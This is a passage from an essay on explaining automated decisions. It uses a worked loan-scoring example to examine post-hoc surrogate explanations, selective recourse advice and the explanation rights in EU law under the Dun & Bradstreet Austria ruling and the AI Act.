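Explaining a decision means saying what brought it about, while justifying it means giving reasons that make it acceptable. Suppose a loan officer refuses a woman out of prejudice, and her income also happens to be below the bank's minimum. The prejudice explains the refusal, even though her income justifies it. The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen calls reasons that justify a decision normative and reasons that explain it motivating.

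Another legal scholar, Gillian Hadfield, thinks that people affected by automated decisions mainly need a justification. In an example of hers that Babic and Cohen discuss, a bank doesn't know why its opaque model refused an applicant. Hadfield would let the bank cite the applicant's credit score, income or short work history, as long as the reason is legitimate and fits the facts. This relaxes the truth requirement, since the applicant's income must really be low but need not have affected the output. Mathilde Cohen takes a similar view of courts. She thinks judges usually need only believe that the reasons they give justify the decision.

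Babic and Cohen object that such reasons teach people the wrong rule. They imagine two pilots flying one behind the other. The leader slows down because of thick cloud but says the gap between the planes had grown too large. Either would be a good reason to slow down. But the next time they meet thick cloud, the second pilot won't expect the leader to slow down, and the planes may collide.

They also describe a racist judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, a reason he never uses against white defendants. Each sentence looks acceptable by itself, and the discrimination shows only when someone compares the cases. A defendant who receives only the justification can't tell that she has grounds to object.

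Human judges may not know their own motives, so Babic and Cohen think it reasonable to tolerate some insincerity from them. They are stricter about automated decisions because developers can choose a model simple enough for people to understand. This is an argument against using opaque models, since a bank that already relies on one is in much the same position as the judge. Babic and Cohen tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake, but not everywhere. Nicholson Price, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2025, suggests that in many medical uses people might accept less understanding for better performance.

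### Whether Fleisher's two claims fit together

Fleisher defends idealized surrogates, yet he also thinks a bank must give its real reasons. If the bank says it refused an applicant a loan because her low income suggested she would default, her income must actually have driven the decision, and she must be able to understand this. Fleisher thinks XAI methods can meet both conditions because they aim at genuine understanding.

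This seems to conflict with his view that a surrogate can provide genuine understanding while misrepresenting the model. The two claims are compatible if the stated reason is true even though the surrogate is partly false. For example, the line 3x + 3y − 9 misrepresents how the bank combines the ratings, but the bank can use it to truthfully tell the applicant at (3,3) that one more point on either rating would have been enough.

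However, Fleisher sees it as a benefit of idealization that it can leave out factors that make a difference. A surrogate that showed only the effects of small changes in income and debt might help an applicant plan, but it could omit the main reason the bank refused her. She would then have useful advice but the wrong idea of why she was refused. To keep both claims, Fleisher needs to add that a surrogate may not omit anything that an honest statement of the reasons would include. Science has no equivalent restriction, because scientists don't owe reasons to the things they model. Biologists can, for example, ignore sexual reproduction when they model vampire bats.

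His example also includes the claim that people with low incomes are more likely to default. A surrogate can show that low income drove the model's output, but it can't support this claim, for which the bank needs repayment data. If the claim is false, the bank can explain the refusal truthfully and still have no justification for it.

### Whether post-hoc explanations are insincere

Babic and Cohen call post-hoc methods "insincere-by-design", though they don't mean that an algorithm can intend to deceive. They compare such a method to a court clerk whom a prisoner asks why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's cases, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells the prisoner that he was refused because he lacked one. The clerk could just as easily have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. The diploma sounds like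 a more respectable reason, but the clerk has no evidence that the judge cared about either.

The comparison suits a surrogate that a developer has fitted to a record of past decisions. It is less fair to LIME, which runs the opaque model on altered versions of the case. A clerk who could do the same would send the prisoner back to the judge with a diploma but otherwise unchanged, and see whether the decision changed. He could also test whether T-shirts made any difference to the judge. The result would still be an approximation, but it would be evidence about what affects the decision.

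Babic and Cohen also object that LIME fits a separate surrogate to each case, so two applicants who compare their explanations may find that the bank gave them different rules. But different local explanations can all be true. In the loan model, an extra point of y raises the output by three for the applicant at (3,3) and by one for an applicant at (1,5), because the increase always equals the applicant's x. The bank would be insincere if it presented either figure as the rule for everyone.

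A defender of simplified accounts can therefore reply that they are honest if the people who receive them know their limits, which Sullivan's framework also requires. In Babic and Cohen's main example, an imaginary law school uses a small neural network to select students by their undergraduate grades and their scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Babic and Cohen themselves suggest that the school could tell a rejected student that a linear approximation gives roughly the formula the network applied, but that this is the school's best guess and not the actual formula.

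Disclosing an explanation's limits prevents deception, but it doesn't give people the true reason for a decision. If the bank sends the formula 3x + 3y − 9 to the applicant at (1,5) and warns her that it is reliable only when both ratings are close to 3, she still won't know why the bank refused her.

### The applicant at (1,5)

Now suppose the bank leaves out the warning. The formula gives this applicant a score of 3 + 15 − 9 = 9, and the model gives her 1 × 5 = 5. Both are below 12, so either score would lead to a refusal. The formula also implies that raising y to 6 would bring her score to 12 and get her the loan. She raises it and reapplies, but the model now gives her 1 × 6 = 6, and the bank refuses her again. As long as her x is 1, the model's score equals her y, which can't go above 6.

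Babic and Cohen's law school could mislead a student in the same way. Their linear approximation of the network is accurate for applicants with average results, around 165 on the LSAT. A student who scored 175 would conclude from it that she needs a grade average of only about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4.

Good advice has to be right about what the model would do after the recommended change. The applicant at (1,5) needs at least two more points in total. She can gain both on x, which gives 3 × 5 = 15, or one on each rating, which gives 2 × 6 = 12. A line built at her own ratings would serve her much better than the one built at (3,3):

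5 + 5(x − 1) + (y − 5) = 5x + y − 5

This local surrogate is exactly right for any change to a single rating, so it would show her that raising y alone can't help and that raising x by two points would be enough. But its advice would be incomplete, because it scores (2,6) at 11 instead of 12, so she would miss the option of raising each rating by one.

To contest the refusal, she needs to know what produced it. Suppose the bank recorded her x as 1 by mistake when it should have been 3. Correcting this would take her score from 5 to 15, whereas raising her y from 5 to 6 would add only one. If she believes the formula the bank gave her, she will think a point on either rating counts equally, and may waste her appeal on the wrong one. She might also want to object to the rule itself. Applicants at (3,4) and (1,6) both have ratings that add up to seven, but the bank scores the first at 12 and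 the second at 6. Someone who thinks the bank adds the ratings has no reason to suspect that it penalizes applicants with uneven ratings, or to ask whether such applicants are more common in some groups than in others. True advice to raise x by two points wouldn't reveal the penalty either.

A journalist who wants a general idea of how the bank assesses people can tolerate more error. The original formula correctly shows that both ratings matter and that higher ones help, even though it gets four of 36 verdicts wrong. But she would be wrong to conclude from it that a high rating can always make up for a low one.

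| Purpose | What has to be true | Harmful falsehood | Harmless falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | what the bank would decide after the recommended change | one more point of y is enough at (1,5) | the bank calculates ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4 |
| Contesting the refusal | which facts and which rule produced it | the bank adds the ratings | the pass mark is 11.9 |
| General insight | the broad pattern across applicants | a high rating always makes up for a low one | the bank approves the applicant at (2,5) |

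None of these purposes requires every claim to be true. Contesting a decision comes closest to what moderate factivists require, because the central claims have to be true. But the bank can't decide for itself which claims are central. The rule that produced the refusal matters to an appeal even if the bank would rather talk about how the applicant could do better next time.

### True explanations that suit the provider

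Companies often give people recourse explanations, which advise them on how to get a better result. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue in *Explanation Hacking* (2024) that a provider can choose such explanations to serve its own interests. In one example, a bank could explain a refused loan by the applicant's age or by her debt. If it offers only advice she can act on, it will mention the debt, even if her age contributed more to the refusal. As in Sullivan's example about race, the advice may be true and still mislead her.

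The applicant at (1,5) could have a similar problem. Suppose customers can raise their y by opening a savings account with the bank. The bank might tell her she would get the loan at (2,6) and not mention that she would also get it at (3,5). Everything it told her would be true, so requiring each statement to be true would not prevent this omission.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh conclude that explanations of AI decisions should aim at understanding instead of recourse. Understanding would protect this applicant. If she knew that the bank multiplies the ratings, she could find both routes herself and check whether the bank had chosen its advice selectively.

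Advice that is true today may also become false when people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues point out in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) that if many applicants act on the same recommendation, they may change the data the lender later uses to refit its model. The new model may then refuse people who followed the recommendation. A bank that promises approval at (2,6) should therefore say how long the promise lasts.

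### What European law requires

The main European ruling on these questions is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

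The loan model shows how little such a statement can convey. The bank could truthfully say that it weighs both ratings equally, since swapping them never changes the score. But for the applicant at (1,5), an extra point of x adds five to the score, while an extra point of y adds one.

A court in Vienna then had to decide what the agency should disclose, and appointed an expert. The expert's list of what to disclose included the customer's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list from the agency of scores that the same rule had produced over about a year, so that the customer could check whether the information was accurate.

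The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025. According to a passage quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, a person may require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" means the explanation must be true, and the requirement that it be intelligible means she must be able to understand it. The loan surrogate fails the first condition because the bank doesn't add the ratings. A printout of a network's weights, which Erasmus and his co-authors would accept as part of a true explanation, would presumably fail the second. Merely handing over an algorithm, according to a summary in Lawyers Week, is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

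According to the same summary, it could be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. This is probably the most practical option for a large neural network, because a lender can test such statements on the model itself. But a single convenient statement of this kind is unlikely to be enough. According to the account of the ruling by the IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used in the automated decision. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The regulator or court can therefore examine the company's account even if she never sees all of it.

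Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation where EU law doesn't already provide one. It covers decisions that significantly affect people and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The person affected can ask the organization using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This wording mostly concerns understanding, and the article doesn't repeat the Court's phrase "actually applied". But a lender that cited factors with no influence on the decision would hardly have explained its main elements. Because only the main elements need explaining, the lender could leave out detail, so the article seems to require true central claims but not a complete account.

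The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in *The National Law Review* in July 2026, reported that amendments had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with those for credit scoring now starting on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it may formally apply already. But the article depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, and lenders may argue that applicants can't use it before the later date.

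The bank with the simple loan model could comply with both laws easily. It could tell the applicant at (1,5) that it multiplied her two ratings, that the result was 5, and that she needed 12.
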